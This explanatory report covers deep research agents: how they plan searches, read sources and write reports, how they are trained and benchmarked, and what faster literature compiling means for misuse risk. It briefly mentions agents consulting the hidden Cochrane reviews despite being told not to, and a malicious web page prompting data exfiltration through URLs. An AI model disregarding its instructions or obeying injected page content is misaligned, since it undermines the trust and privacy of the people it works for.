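# Deep research agents and the compiling of scattered technical literature: what they can do and what this means for misuse

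## What is a deep research agent, and why did it raise a safety question?

A deep research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads many sources, revises its plan as it goes and writes a report with little human direction. The user types a question and some minutes later gets a structured report with links to the sources for its claims. The first such products reached the public between December 2024 and April 2025, and their makers offered them to analysts, students, scientists and car buyers.

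Deep research agents also unsettled the old assumption that dangerous knowledge is hard to use when it is scattered. Much of the technical information that could help someone cause serious harm is already public, in journal articles, theses, patents and manuals, but finding the right pieces and fitting them together takes time and training. The agents do this work, which is called literature compiling.

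### How it differs from search and from a chatbot

*Deep Research Agents*, a survey by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), defines these agents as systems that run on large language models (the text-generating models behind chatbots) and combine "dynamic reasoning, adaptive planning, and iterative tool use" to gather and analyse outside information. They produce a full answer to an open-ended question. "Adaptive" and "iterative" are the important words in that definition, since the agent revises its plan as it learns more and uses its tools repeatedly.

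Suppose someone wants to know why honeybee colonies in one region have declined. A search engine returns a list of pages, which the person has to open and judge. If one page mentions a parasite, the person has to notice it and search for the parasite separately. A chatbot answering from memory quickly writes a fluent paragraph from its training data, but it has no access to anything newer, and the reader has no source to check.

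A chatbot that makes one search before answering is better placed. It sends a query and bases its answer on the handful of pages that come back. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and in its early form, as Huang and colleagues describe it, the system follows a fixed sequence of retrieving and then writing. If the retrieved pages mention the parasite but not how far it has spread, the chatbot answers without searching again. A deep research agent would search for the parasite next, and then for regional surveys. It might drop an early idea about pesticides after reading a paper that contradicts it, and it would start writing only after many rounds of searching and reading.

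The last two differ in degree, since engineers have also built retrieval systems that search repeatedly. The companies distinguish them by purpose. On its help pages, OpenAI recommends ordinary search for quick facts and a short summary with links, and deep research for a slower reading of many sources that ends in a documented report. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, separated the two in the same way, launching web search in March 2025 and a distinct Research feature a month later. According to Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025), Research differs by running multiple searches that build on each other, with the model deciding what to look into next.

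### From one product to a common feature

Research prototypes came before the products. Google released the first product with "Deep Research" in its name on 11 December 2024, for paying subscribers to its Gemini assistant. Citron (2024), in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, described a tool that drafts a research plan for the user to revise or approve, then searches several times, basing each new search on something of interest it has found. Citron promised hours of research in minutes. According to a footnote, Google estimated how long a person would need to read everything the tool browsed and compared that with the time the tool took to produce a report. This comparison does not measure how long people take to do the same job. A skilled researcher skips most of what a search turns up, so the tool probably saves them less time than Google estimated, though that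 may not be true for someone who cannot tell which pages to skip.

OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 with an agent of the same name. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the agent worked for 5 to 30 minutes and read hundreds of online sources to do what would take a human "many hours". Pro subscribers got it first, with up to 100 queries a month. By 24 April, free users had five a month.

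Perplexity, a company known for its AI search engine, announced its own Deep Research on 14 February. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) remarked that the three products did effectively the same thing: they took a task, collected information from a large number of websites, and had a model turn it into a report. Engadget's *Perplexity has its own ‘Deep Research’ tool now too* (2025) reported that people without a subscription could run up to five queries a day for free from the first day. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, introduced DeepSearch as its first agent on 19 February in *Grok 3 Beta* (2025). Anthropic's Research arrived on 15 April.

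Five companies had entered the market in about four months, and a basic version had become free in about two months, so any judgment that assumed few people had access was soon out of date.

Systems that no company controls appeared over the same months. Huang and colleagues list more than a dozen research agents that work with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run. Search-o1, which ran on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was released in January 2025, before OpenAI's product. DeepResearcher, from April 2025, used an Alibaba model with only seven billion parameters, small enough for a good home computer. A company that hosts an agent can watch for abuse, block certain requests and close accounts, but nobody can do this with a copy on someone else's machine. The search services and websites that the copy depends on can still refuse to serve it.

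Since mid-2025, deep research has been moving into general agents that do many kinds of office work, with research as one step. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it combined deep research with Operator, an earlier agent that acts on websites through a remote browser, and added tools for running code and accessing a user's own files. ChatGPT agent is no longer available, and OpenAI now directs users with long tasks to ChatGPT Work, which it launched on 9 July 2026. *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (McNeal, 2026) describes ChatGPT Work as an agent that gathers material across apps and files, turns it into documents, spreadsheets or presentations, and can stay on one task for hours. Anthropic had moved into office work some months earlier with a competing product, Claude Cowork, according to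 Geo News' *OpenAI unveils AI agent to complete work tasks across apps* (2026).

*Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) likewise announced two new versions of Google's agent for software developers in April 2026, one for speed and one for thoroughness. It says that the same research infrastructure also powers features in the Gemini app, Google Search, Google Finance and the note-taking tool NotebookLM, and that producing a report can be the first step in a longer automated process. In science, that process may run from a first idea to a finished paper. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides it into eight stages and places deep research agents in the second, the literature review.

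TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) reports that all four chatbots still offered a separate research mode in October 2026. But a safety assessment that covered only products called "deep research" would now miss much of the relevant use.

### Why gathering public facts can matter

OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025), a user guide updated in September 2026, recommends the tool especially where the relevant information is "scattered across many sources". Gathering such information is usually just a convenience, but it can also create a risk. OpenAI explains this most clearly in its discussion of privacy in the *Deep Research System Card* (2025). A system card is a developer's published report on the tests, risks and safeguards of a model or product. A person's address, phone number, interests and family ties may each sit on a different website and reveal little separately,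 but together they can give an unexpectedly full picture of that person's life. OpenAI treated assembling these facts as a risk in its own right, even though each was already public.

Compiling technical knowledge raises the same worry, but it is harder than compiling facts about a person, which only need to be put side by side. Findings from different papers may contradict each other, hold only under particular conditions, or omit a detail that the writers thought too obvious to mention, so combining them takes judgment. Most of this knowledge is also dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Vaccine designers and hospital planners, for example, use research on how a disease spreads, and they would be the first to lose out if an agent refused to work with it.

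The safety question is what changes when a machine can gather published but scattered hazardous knowledge in minutes. If the work of gathering it has held some people back, agents remove an unplanned protection that would be hard to restore. A sceptic can reply that anyone with a search engine and patience could already find the pages, and that reading them was never the hard part. Much of the difficulty of laboratory work lies in tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing or from colleagues and seldom write down in full. A bread recipe, for example, gives the quantities and the oven temperature but still leaves a beginner unsure when the dough is ready. If that kind of knowledge is the main obstacle, a faster literature review adds little risk.

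The safety question depends partly on which sources an agent can access. At launch, OpenAI's tool could read the open web and any files the user supplied, which left out much of the scholarly literature behind subscriptions. OpenAI planned from the start to add subscription and internal sources, and since February 2026 users have been able to connect the tool to outside apps and data services.

### How researchers and developers frame the danger

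Researchers try to answer this question by measuring uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with the other resources they could use, such as ordinary web search. Suppose ten people try to fix their leaking dishwashers with the manual and a search engine, and six succeed. Another ten also have an AI system, and seven succeed. The uplift is one extra repair per ten people, but someone who looked only at the second group might credit the AI with all seven. The same mistake is possible in studies of misuse, because a system can give impressive answers about a dangerous subject and still provide almost no uplift if a search engine would have led the same person to the same information.

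Uplift also depends on the user's expertise. An expert can already find and read the literature, so a deep research agent mainly saves them time. A novice, someone with little or no training in the field, could gain much more, or could end up with a long report they can neither check nor put into practice. Studies define "novice" differently, so a result for one group of novices may not hold for another.

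Developers have to weigh all this when they decide about release. Several use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, that trigger stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. The most relevant here is OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry. According to the ChatGPT agent system card, a model reaches it if it can "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI placed its first deep research model below this threshold. Five months later, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent as if it had reached the threshold.

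For a model below the threshold, a developer can argue that the system is safe to release because it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question. This inability argument does not depend on safeguards holding, because if the ability is missing, a user who gets past every safeguard still gains nothing useful. The developer therefore needs evidence of the model's full ability. Refusals are poor evidence of inability, because a model may refuse a question it could have answered.

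Testers get around this by using a helpful-only model, which is a test version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. For deep research, OpenAI called such a model "rails free" in its privacy tests and "pre-mitigation" in its tests for catastrophic risk, and it kept the pre-mitigation version out of its products. Browsing makes the inability argument harder to defend, because an agent can draw on what it finds online as well as what its model learned in training.

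Nearly all the evidence on these questions comes from biology, with some from chemistry. OpenAI tracks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but it wrote in the deep research system card that it concentrates on the first two because they have "the lowest barriers to entry". A nuclear weapon requires material that governments guard closely, so a well-written report does not remove the main obstacle to building one. The developers feared that lack of knowledge was a larger part of the obstacle in biology.

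Another reason, a practical one, is that biologists and biosecurity groups had already written test questions about laboratory methods, planning and troubleshooting, which a developer could give a new model before launch. Cybersecurity also gets heavy testing, but OpenAI tested deep research's cybersecurity skills with hacking exercises, which provide little evidence about its ability to compile literature. Findings from biology may not carry over to fields where less has been published or the physical work is easier.

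OpenAI expected the informational barrier to biological threats to fall. In February 2025 it urged others to prepare for a world in which that barrier is "drastically lower", for example by strengthening physical security for the materials such threats require.

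## How does an agent turn hundreds of sources into one report?

A deep research agent searches, reads and takes notes in a loop until it has enough material to write the report. Its language model can only produce text, so it writes short commands to run a search or open a web page. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out each command and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step.

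The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the scale of the work. Suppose a boatbuilder asks an agent which aluminium alloys best resist corrosion in seawater, and why. The agent splits the question into 8 sub-questions and runs 5 searches on each, with 10 results per search. It opens 120 of the 400 results. Each page contains 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 3,000 words of English, so the agent reads 480,000 tokens. It writes a 200-token note on each page, then writes the report from those 24,000 tokens of notes. A person who spent 15 minutes on each page would need 30 hours to read all 120.

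### The loop in symbols

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the loop to three tools: search, fetch and stop. The agent starts from *q*, the user's question. A search returns the top *k* results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet of text. A fetch returns the content of the page at one address. The material gathered in this way forms the evidence pool,

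*D* = {*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ},

where each *d* is one piece of evidence and *n* is the number of pieces. When the agent chooses to stop, the model writes the report *r*:

*r* = *f*(*q*, *D*).

Here *f* stands for the model, which turns a question and a pool of evidence into text. Yu and colleagues give *f* a subscript, θ, for the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that don't change during a run. A report can therefore draw on both the evidence in *D* and what θ holds from training. Only the claims that came from *D* link to a source that a reader can check.

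The formula leaves out how the agent decides what to search for. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, a survey of these systems, fill this in. The agent first turns the question into a plan *P*, a list of sub-questions *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. It then writes a set of search queries for each sub-question:

*Q*ᵢ = *M*(*P*, *s*ᵢ, *E*).

*M* is the model that writes the queries, and *E* is the evidence collected so far, which has the same role as *D*. The formula includes *E*, so each new search can depend on what earlier searches found.

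Yu and colleagues also use the symbols to define a good report. Its claims should be supported by the evidence in *D*, and it should reconcile conflicting sources and meet every requirement in *q*. They require all three because a report can cover every part of a question with very little evidence for its claims.

### From the question to the search results

Agents differ in what they do before they search. Most of those that Huang and colleagues surveyed, including Grok, plan directly from the user's first message. OpenAI's agent asks clarifying questions first. A useful one for the boatbuilder would be whether the hull has welds. Google's agent drafts a plan for the user to confirm or change. A researcher could, for example, name the scientific databases that the agent should prioritise (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Plan review is off by default for programmers who build on Google's agent, according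 to Google's technical guide, *Gemini Deep Research agent*.

Since February 2026, OpenAI has let users restrict a search to sites they trust, watch the agent's progress and interrupt it with new instructions or sources.

The plan for the boatbuilder might have sub-questions on how salt water corrodes aluminium, which alloys shipyards use, what happens at welds and where aluminium touches another metal, and how much water temperature, coatings, maintenance and price matter. A mistake at this stage is serious because the later searches follow from the plan. Zhang and colleagues found that plans are often brittle when the question is ambiguous, and that an invented step can cause errors later in the run.

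An agent can search by sending its query straight to a search engine's programming interface, which returns structured results quickly and cheaply. Some agents query scientific databases in the same way. But this method often fails on pages that load their content only when a visitor clicks or scrolls, and on sites that require a login. Other agents therefore operate a web browser. In their survey, Huang and colleagues describe how Manus, a commercial agent, opens a separate browser for each research session, clicks on links, scrolls, fills in forms and downloads PDFs. Browsing reaches more material, but it is slower and more can go wrong. They expect agents to combine the two methods.

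The agent now has to choose which results to open from only their titles, addresses and snippets. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the engineers who built Anthropic's Research feature, whose human testers noticed that early versions consistently chose content farms, sites written to rank highly in search engines, over more authoritative sources such as academic PDFs. The engineers added advice on judging sources to the agent's instructions, which helped. In a technical field, this weakness could ruin a report, since the most useful source may be a thesis or conference paper that ranks far down the results.

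### From the pages to the report

Some agents receive the full text of a page when they open it, and others get a shortened version. *SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud's Post-Training Team, 2026) describes an agent whose "visit" tool takes a web address and a goal. A second model reads the page and returns a summary fitted to that goal. If the agent visits a long paper on marine alloys to learn about welds, it gets back what the paper reports about welds and little else. A second visit with another goal returns a different summary. DeepResearcher, one of the open systems in Huang and colleagues' survey, reads a page in segments and decides after each one whether the next is likely to be worth reading.

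Many visits to web pages fail. Yu and colleagues list dead links, sites that block automated visitors, and video or audio that the agent cannot process. Developers also set limits. For example, OpenAI stopped its deep research model from making up web addresses and visiting them, because a malicious page might have tricked the model into sending out a user's private data inside an address. The same model could run short Python programs to analyse data and draw graphs. For the boatbuilder, an agent might use Python to convert corrosion rates from several papers into the same unit.

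After each batch of reading, the agent compares what it has with what it still needs. Anthropic's instructions for its research agents, which Willison also quotes, include this step, followed by choosing a tool and a query and then repeating the process. For instance, if a source mentioned corrosion at the welds in passing and the notes had nothing on welding, the agent would search for it.

Agents have trouble deciding when to stop searching. Yu and colleagues list stopping too early as a typical fault of search agents, while Anthropic's early agents sometimes searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. The SearchArt agent has a "check" tool that scores from 0 to 100 how well the evidence supports a proposed answer. The agent may give a definite answer only if the score is above 90; otherwise it must search further or decline to give one. This rule suits questions with a single answer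 better than open-ended reports, where no one can say exactly when the evidence is complete. Google sets a hard limit of 60 minutes on each run.

OpenAI found at launch that its model passed more expert-level tasks when it could use its tools more often. But the Huawei team found that many of the longest runs during training were repetitive searches that turned up little. More searching seems to help as long as it brings in new evidence.

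The agent then writes the report. SearchArt divides this work between a planner, which builds the outline as it collects evidence, and a writer, which drafts the chapters in parallel and joins them into one text. The outline determines which notes appear together. If the boatbuilder's report has one chapter on alloys and another on welds, the model may never compare how different alloys behave when welded, even if its notes contain the answer.

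Some systems add the citations last. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a separate agent for citations in Anthropic's system. OpenAI's agent can cite specific sentences or passages, which makes a claim much easier to check than if it linked to a long PDF. A cited page can still support the sentence only partly, which is one of the errors that tests of finished reports look for.

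### Fitting the reading into a limited window

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In June 2025 the limit for Anthropic's research system was 200,000 tokens, less than half of what the agent in the boatbuilder example reads. Google Cloud's *Gemini Deep Research Agent* gives a limit of 1,048,576 tokens for Google's current agent, more than enough for all 120 pages.

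A larger context window only partly solves the problem. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, models recall information less accurately as their windows fill up, which engineers call context rot. One cause is that models relate every token in the window to every other token, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs. The boatbuilder's 24,000 tokens of notes make about 576 million pairs, while the full 480,000 tokens would make about 230 billion, or 400 times as many. Another cause is that training data contains fewer long texts than short ones. The decline is gradual, and Anthropic says that models remain highly capable with long contexts, but they become more likely to miss a single measurement on page 90 of 120.

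Engineers therefore try to keep only the most useful text in the context window. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026) demonstrates three ways of doing this with an agent that compares the organisms used in research on ageing. The agent reads eight invented review articles, which total about 329,000 tokens. Without these methods, the articles would accumulate in the window along with the agent's own reasoning.

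The least drastic remedy is to delete old pages from the window and leave a short marker showing that the agent has read them. The agent can reopen a page if it needs it again. By default, Anthropic's software starts doing this at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results. A more drastic step is compaction, in which the model summarises everything so far and continues from the summary. This normally begins at 150,000 tokens. The agent can also save notes in a file outside the window and read them later, even in a new session. Anthropic's research system saved its plan in such a file because the plan could otherwise have been lost once the window overflowed.

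Summaries and notes lose detail, and the agent has to choose what to keep before it knows what will matter. In the boatbuilder example, it reduces 4,000 tokens of page text to 200 tokens of notes. Suppose it records that one alloy lost very little metal in a two-year test, but leaves out that the water was unusually cold. When it later reads that temperature affects the result, it may not go back to the earlier paper to check. Compression is therefore a more serious problem for compiling technical literature than for, say, comparing car prices.

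### What parallel sub-agents add

Another way around the limit is to use several agents. In Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent plans the work and typically starts three to five sub-agents at once. Each sub-agent investigates one part of the question in its own context window. Anthropic says that in designs like this, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens or more and return a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

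If the boatbuilder's agent gave each of its 8 sub-questions to a separate sub-agent, each sub-agent would read 15 pages, or 60,000 tokens, which fits easily in a 200,000-token window. The lead agent would receive between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens from them in total and would never see the pages.

Anthropic's engineers reported that running sub-agents in parallel, and letting each use several tools at once, cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. Dividing the work also seemed to improve the results. A lead agent using Claude Opus 4, with sub-agents using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American firms. The group of agents divided the search and succeeded, while the single agent failed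 because it searched for them one after another.

This task suited the design unusually well, since an agent can look up each company's board without knowing anything about the others. Groups of agents also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times for single agents, so some of the improvement may have come from reading more. Willison, who had been sceptical of such systems, found the engineers' account convincing.

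Sub-agents work less well on questions whose parts depend on each other. Suppose one reads that a certain alloy weakens when heated, and another reads that a common welding method makes the metal very hot. Neither finding looks important alone, and the lead agent can connect them only if the summaries include both. Clear instructions reduce this risk. Anthropic's engineers learned to give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and definite boundaries. Before they improved the instructions in this way, the lead agent sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question.

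Huang and colleagues point out that a single agent has an advantage in training because developers can train it on the whole task, from question to answer. With a group of agents, it is hard to tell which ones made the result better or worse.

### How the models learned to browse

OpenAI trained its deep research model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training process adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model learns which sequences of searches tend to work by trying many of them, so nobody has to write out the correct sequence.

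The OpenAI system card describes two types of training task. Some had a definite answer and were easy to mark against an answer key. Others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of what a good response should contain. A rubric for the boatbuilder's question might give credit for naming suitable alloys, explaining the effect of welds and stating how long the tests lasted. Another AI model, which reasons step by step, marked the responses. The model being trained learned from these tasks to search, click, scroll, interpret files, use Python and combine material from many websites. It also learned to backtrack when a line of search failed.

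This kind of training depends heavily on the grading. If a rubric gives credit for stating how long a test lasted but not for checking whether two tests are comparable, training will do little to teach the model to compare them. Answer keys are more reliable, but they exist only for questions that someone has already answered.

OpenAI did not publish its scoring formula. The Huawei team published theirs, for an agent built on an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters:

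*R* = *R*(outcome) + λ₁*R*(format) + λ₂*R*(turn).

*R* is the total score for one run. The outcome score measures whether the final answer is correct. Fixed rules check the answer first, for example by comparing numbers, and an AI model judges the cases that the rules cannot settle. The format score is 1 if the agent wrote every tool command correctly and 0 otherwise. The turn score is −1 for a run that ends immediately, rises to 1 for a run of reasonable length, and falls to −1 for a run that uses up its allowance. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much format and length count compared with a correct answer.

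During training, the agent attempts each question several times, and the software compares each attempt's score with the average for that question. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat attempts that beat the average and less likely to repeat the rest. The method uses only questions that the agent sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, because the agent learns nothing from a question when every attempt has the same outcome.

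The Huawei team wanted questions that no model could answer from memory or from a single page. They started from obscure subjects, had an agent collect facts about them from across the web, and linked the facts into a large network. They then wrote questions about parts of the network where the evidence was spread over many sources. They removed or gave low priority to questions that a model could answer without searching, and discarded those that even a stronger agent could never solve. The remaining questions covered general subjects, but answering them requires gathering scattered evidence, as compiling literature does. A model that learns to do this by moving from one page to another can apply the skill to any subject that the web covers.

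### How long a report takes and what it costs

Google publishes the most detailed cost figures, which are estimates for programmers who pay per task. They come from the version of its guide available in November 2026. OpenAI sells deep research as part of a subscription, and its figure for run time dates from the launch in February 2025.

| Product | Time per report | Searches and reading | Price or allowance |
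|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research (2025) | 5 to 30 minutes | Hundreds of online sources | 25 reports a month on the Plus plan and 250 on Pro, as of April 2025 |
| Google Deep Research (November 2026) | Usually under 20 minutes, at most 60 | About 80 searches and 250,000 tokens of input | About $1 to $3 per report |
| Google Deep Research Max (November 2026) | Usually under 20 minutes, at most 60 | Up to about 160 searches and 900,000 tokens of input | About $3 to $7 per report |

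Google gives one set of run times for both of its versions, although Max probably takes longer on average because it does more.

The input figures count much of the same text repeatedly, because an agent sends it to the model again at every step. Google estimates that 50 to 70% of the input is "cached", meaning that the system has already processed it and can reuse the result. On that basis, a typical run of the standard version takes in 75,000 to 125,000 tokens of new text, or about 19 to 31 full pages at 4,000 tokens a page. A large Max run would take in about 68 to 113 pages. These are rough estimates, and the true numbers would be higher if the system shortens pages before the model reads them. Still, 80 searches can easily return several hundred results, so the agent probably sees only a title and a snippet for most of them. The boatbuilder's agent, which runs 40 searches and reads 120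 full pages, searches less and reads more than Google's typical run.

Even so, reading all 120 of the boatbuilder's pages would take a person 30 hours, 90 times as long as a 20-minute run. The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how hard it will be for an agent. When OpenAI tested its model on expert-level tasks, the model's success was more closely related to a task's estimated economic value than to the time it would take a person. A review that takes a person weeks only because there is so much to read may therefore be fairly easy for an agent, while a short one that depends on judging which of two experiments to trust could be much harder.

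## How well do these agents compile technical literature, and where do they fail?

Published tests suggest that both kinds of review are still hard for agents. By late 2026 the best systems could find an obscure fact on the web about nine times in ten, but they missed most of the papers that specialists cite and often misjudged what a group of studies showed. Many of their citations led to real, relevant pages that did not fully support the sentence that cited them.

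Agents need separate tests for finding a rare fact, covering a field, reconciling sources that disagree and citing correctly, because an agent can be excellent at one and poor at another. Most public tests use ordinary subjects such as dentistry, heart disease and African languages, though SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has its own literature-search questions.

### Finding a rare fact

The usual test of this ability is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025. According to LLM Reference's *BrowseComp*, it has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the open web, with short answers that are easy to check. An invented question in this style might ask for the only village that matches three clues, each of which fits many villages: its baker was once a ship's cook, its church lost its spire in a storm, and its football club folded in the 1980s.

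The two earliest scores in the table come from Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a secondary listing. The score for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the others from Steel.dev, which collects published results.

| System | Date of release or score | BrowseComp score | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | February 2025 | 51.5% | No |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 68.9% | No |
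| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 77.9% | No |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 90.1% | No |
| Claude Mythos 5, several agents | June 2026 | 93.3% | No |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 91.2% | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5% | No |
| AREX-2 | September 2026 | 84.0% | Yes |

The best scores rose from about 50% to 90% in 14 months and have changed little since, probably because the test leaves little room for improvement. Open models have stayed close behind. AREX-2 has 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3, yet it outscored the strongest OpenAI model of nine months earlier.

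Ordinary users will probably not get quite the same performance. Developers often report results at a model's highest effort setting, and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% with a budget of 10 million tokens, about 40 times the input of a typical run of Google's standard research agent.

The format of the questions probably helps explain the rapid progress. Short answers are easy to mark in training, and an agent can stop once it finds one that fits every clue, whereas a survey of a whole field has no such stopping point.

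### Covering a field

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoBench*, tested coverage against 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models. The surveys sort 3,815 papers into categories, an average of 53 papers each. Seven deep research agents received only a survey's topic and had to find the papers and organise them. If *E* is the experts' list of papers and *A* is the agent's, the two main measures are

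recall = |*E* ∩ *A*| / |*E*| and precision = |*E* ∩ *A*| / |*A*|.

Recall is the share of the papers cited by the experts that the agent found, and precision is the share of the agent's papers that the experts cited.

OpenAI's agent did best in these runs, which took place in November and December 2025. It found 20.9% of the experts' papers, or about 11 per survey, with a precision of 29.3%. The other six agents found between 3% and 15%. Qwen's agent found only 4%, even though it often listed the survey it was supposed to match.

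Some of the lower scores may be unfair. The instructions for three agents limited them to papers on one preprint site, and the instructions for Google's agent described every topic as part of AI alignment because of a template error.

A 2026 repeat with newer models showed only a small improvement, which came mainly from longer lists. GPT-5.6 Sol found 23.8% of the papers and Qwen3.8-Max found 25.1%, but Qwen3.8-Max listed 171 papers per survey with a precision of only 8%. The repeat was also harder, because the models received a neutral description instead of the survey's title and were told not to copy existing surveys, so the real improvement may be larger than the scores suggest.

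No human took the search part of the test. A survey's reference list reflects one team's choices, and a second team would leave out some of the papers the first included, so 100% is not a realistic target. Low recall also matters less for some purposes. Someone who needs one workable way to join two aluminium plates can ignore the other forty papers on the subject.

Two graduate students provided a human baseline for the organising part. They and several models sorted the papers from ten of the surveys, using only titles and abstracts. The score measured how closely the chain of headings above each paper matched the experts' version. After an adjustment for the number of levels, the students averaged 54% and Kimi K3, the best model on simple grouping, scored 41%. The students and the models did about equally well on simple grouping, where the models agreed with the published surveys more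 than the two students agreed with each other. The models' main weakness was building the deeper structure that shows which ideas belong under which.

Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025), in *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, compared whole reports with published surveys. They asked OpenAI's and Google's agents to cover the same topics as three surveys of language technology for Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya, then rated the results themselves. They rated both agents below average at picking out the most valuable research, and found better and more recent work on a wider range of topics through ordinary Google searches. The agents did make up relatively little. Six reports are too few for firm conclusions, and both products have changed greatly since.

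Results are more encouraging on a newer test, *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which used Wikipedia to build 144 research questions in 24 subject areas, with 44,102 marking criteria. It measures breadth *B*, the coverage of the main directions of research, and depth *D*, how far a report follows each one. The overall score is the geometric mean, √(*B* × *D*), which penalises a report that is strong on only one of the two. A report with 80% breadth and 40% depth would score about 57%. The best of 16 agents reached 57.04% in October 2026. However, Wikipedia has already gathered and arranged material on these subjects, so covering them is probably easier than covering a literature that nobody has summarised.

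Systematic reviews in medicine offer a stricter comparison, because experts search databases with a fixed method and screen every result against stated criteria. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, a 2025 study of dental implant literature, human reviewers found 23 relevant articles. ChatGPT's deep research selected 13, of which 11 were correct and the other two were irrelevant or did not exist. It took 19 minutes, while the two reviewers took 13 and 15 hours. That would be excellent for a first look at a subject, but missing about half of the relevant articles would be unacceptable for a treatment guideline.

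Even several search tools combined can still miss key papers. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026) compared five tools, including ChatGPT-5 and the medical database PubMed, with four expert reviews in cardiology. Of the 59 main references in those reviews, 26 appeared in none of the tools' results. The tools returned only about ten articles per query, so an agent that kept searching might have found more. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a 2026 review, concluded that language models can write database queries but cannot yet search for or screen studies alone rigorously enough for a systematic review.

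### Reconciling studies that disagree

Once an agent has found all the relevant papers, it still has to do the hardest part of the work, which is deciding how much weight to give each one. Suppose the boatbuilder's agent finds four studies that favour one alloy and two that favour another. Counting the studies would put the first alloy ahead, but the other two may have lasted longer or used warmer water.

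In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), Jung, Diniz and colleagues tested this skill with systematic reviews by the organisation Cochrane. They turned each review's aim into a question and compared the agent's answer with the experts' conclusions. The main test used 268 reviews, all published after the training cutoffs of the models in the main comparison.

The scoring splits each answer into single statements. If an answer has *n* statements, of which the review supports *S* and contradicts *C*, then

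precision = (*S*/*n*) × (1 − *C*/*n*).

Recall is the share of the experts' conclusions that the answer covers. The final score, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose an answer makes 20 statements, of which the review supports 10 and contradicts 2. Its precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If it also covers 4 of the experts' 8 points, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.47.

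OpenAI's o3 deep research model averaged 0.337, the best result in the main comparison. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, later reached 0.411. Both results come from a version of the test that hid the Cochrane review. With access to the review, the o3 model scored 0.508, and Jung and colleagues saw agents look up the experts' conclusion even when told not to use it. Finding an existing review is a sensible way to answer a medical question, but only if one exists. For scattered findings that nobody has combined, the score without the review is the better guide.

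When a filter hid the reviews, web access gave some models little or no advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.291 from memory and 0.297 with search, while GPT-5.1's score fell from 0.332 to 0.300. The filter also blocked some harmless pages, which may explain part of this result.

The scores probably exaggerate how often the agents were wrong, because a true statement counts against an answer if the Cochrane review does not support it. Two doctors who judged precision on a sample of statements agreed on only 69% of them. Copying the experts' own conclusions gave a score of 0.95, so a good answer can score highly, but this does not show how well an independent human would do.

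Contradictions are stronger evidence of error. Depending on the system, 45% to 84% of answers contained at least one statement that contradicted the review. Long answers had more chances to contradict it, and GPT-5.1's contained about 50 statements each, but some of the errors were serious. Models got the direction of a treatment's effect wrong, overstated weak evidence or gave one general conclusion where the review had distinguished between several outcomes.

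More searching would not have fixed most of these errors. Jung and colleagues read 20 agent logs closely and found faulty synthesis in 18, but problems with finding or choosing sources in only 6. In the survey test, by contrast, the main obstacle was finding the papers, perhaps because a survey needs dozens of them, while a narrow medical question may depend on a few.

### Citing correctly

Agents are much better at citing real, relevant pages than at citing pages that support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined reports from 14 language models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but that factual support was the weakest point for every provider. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models fabricated 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited.

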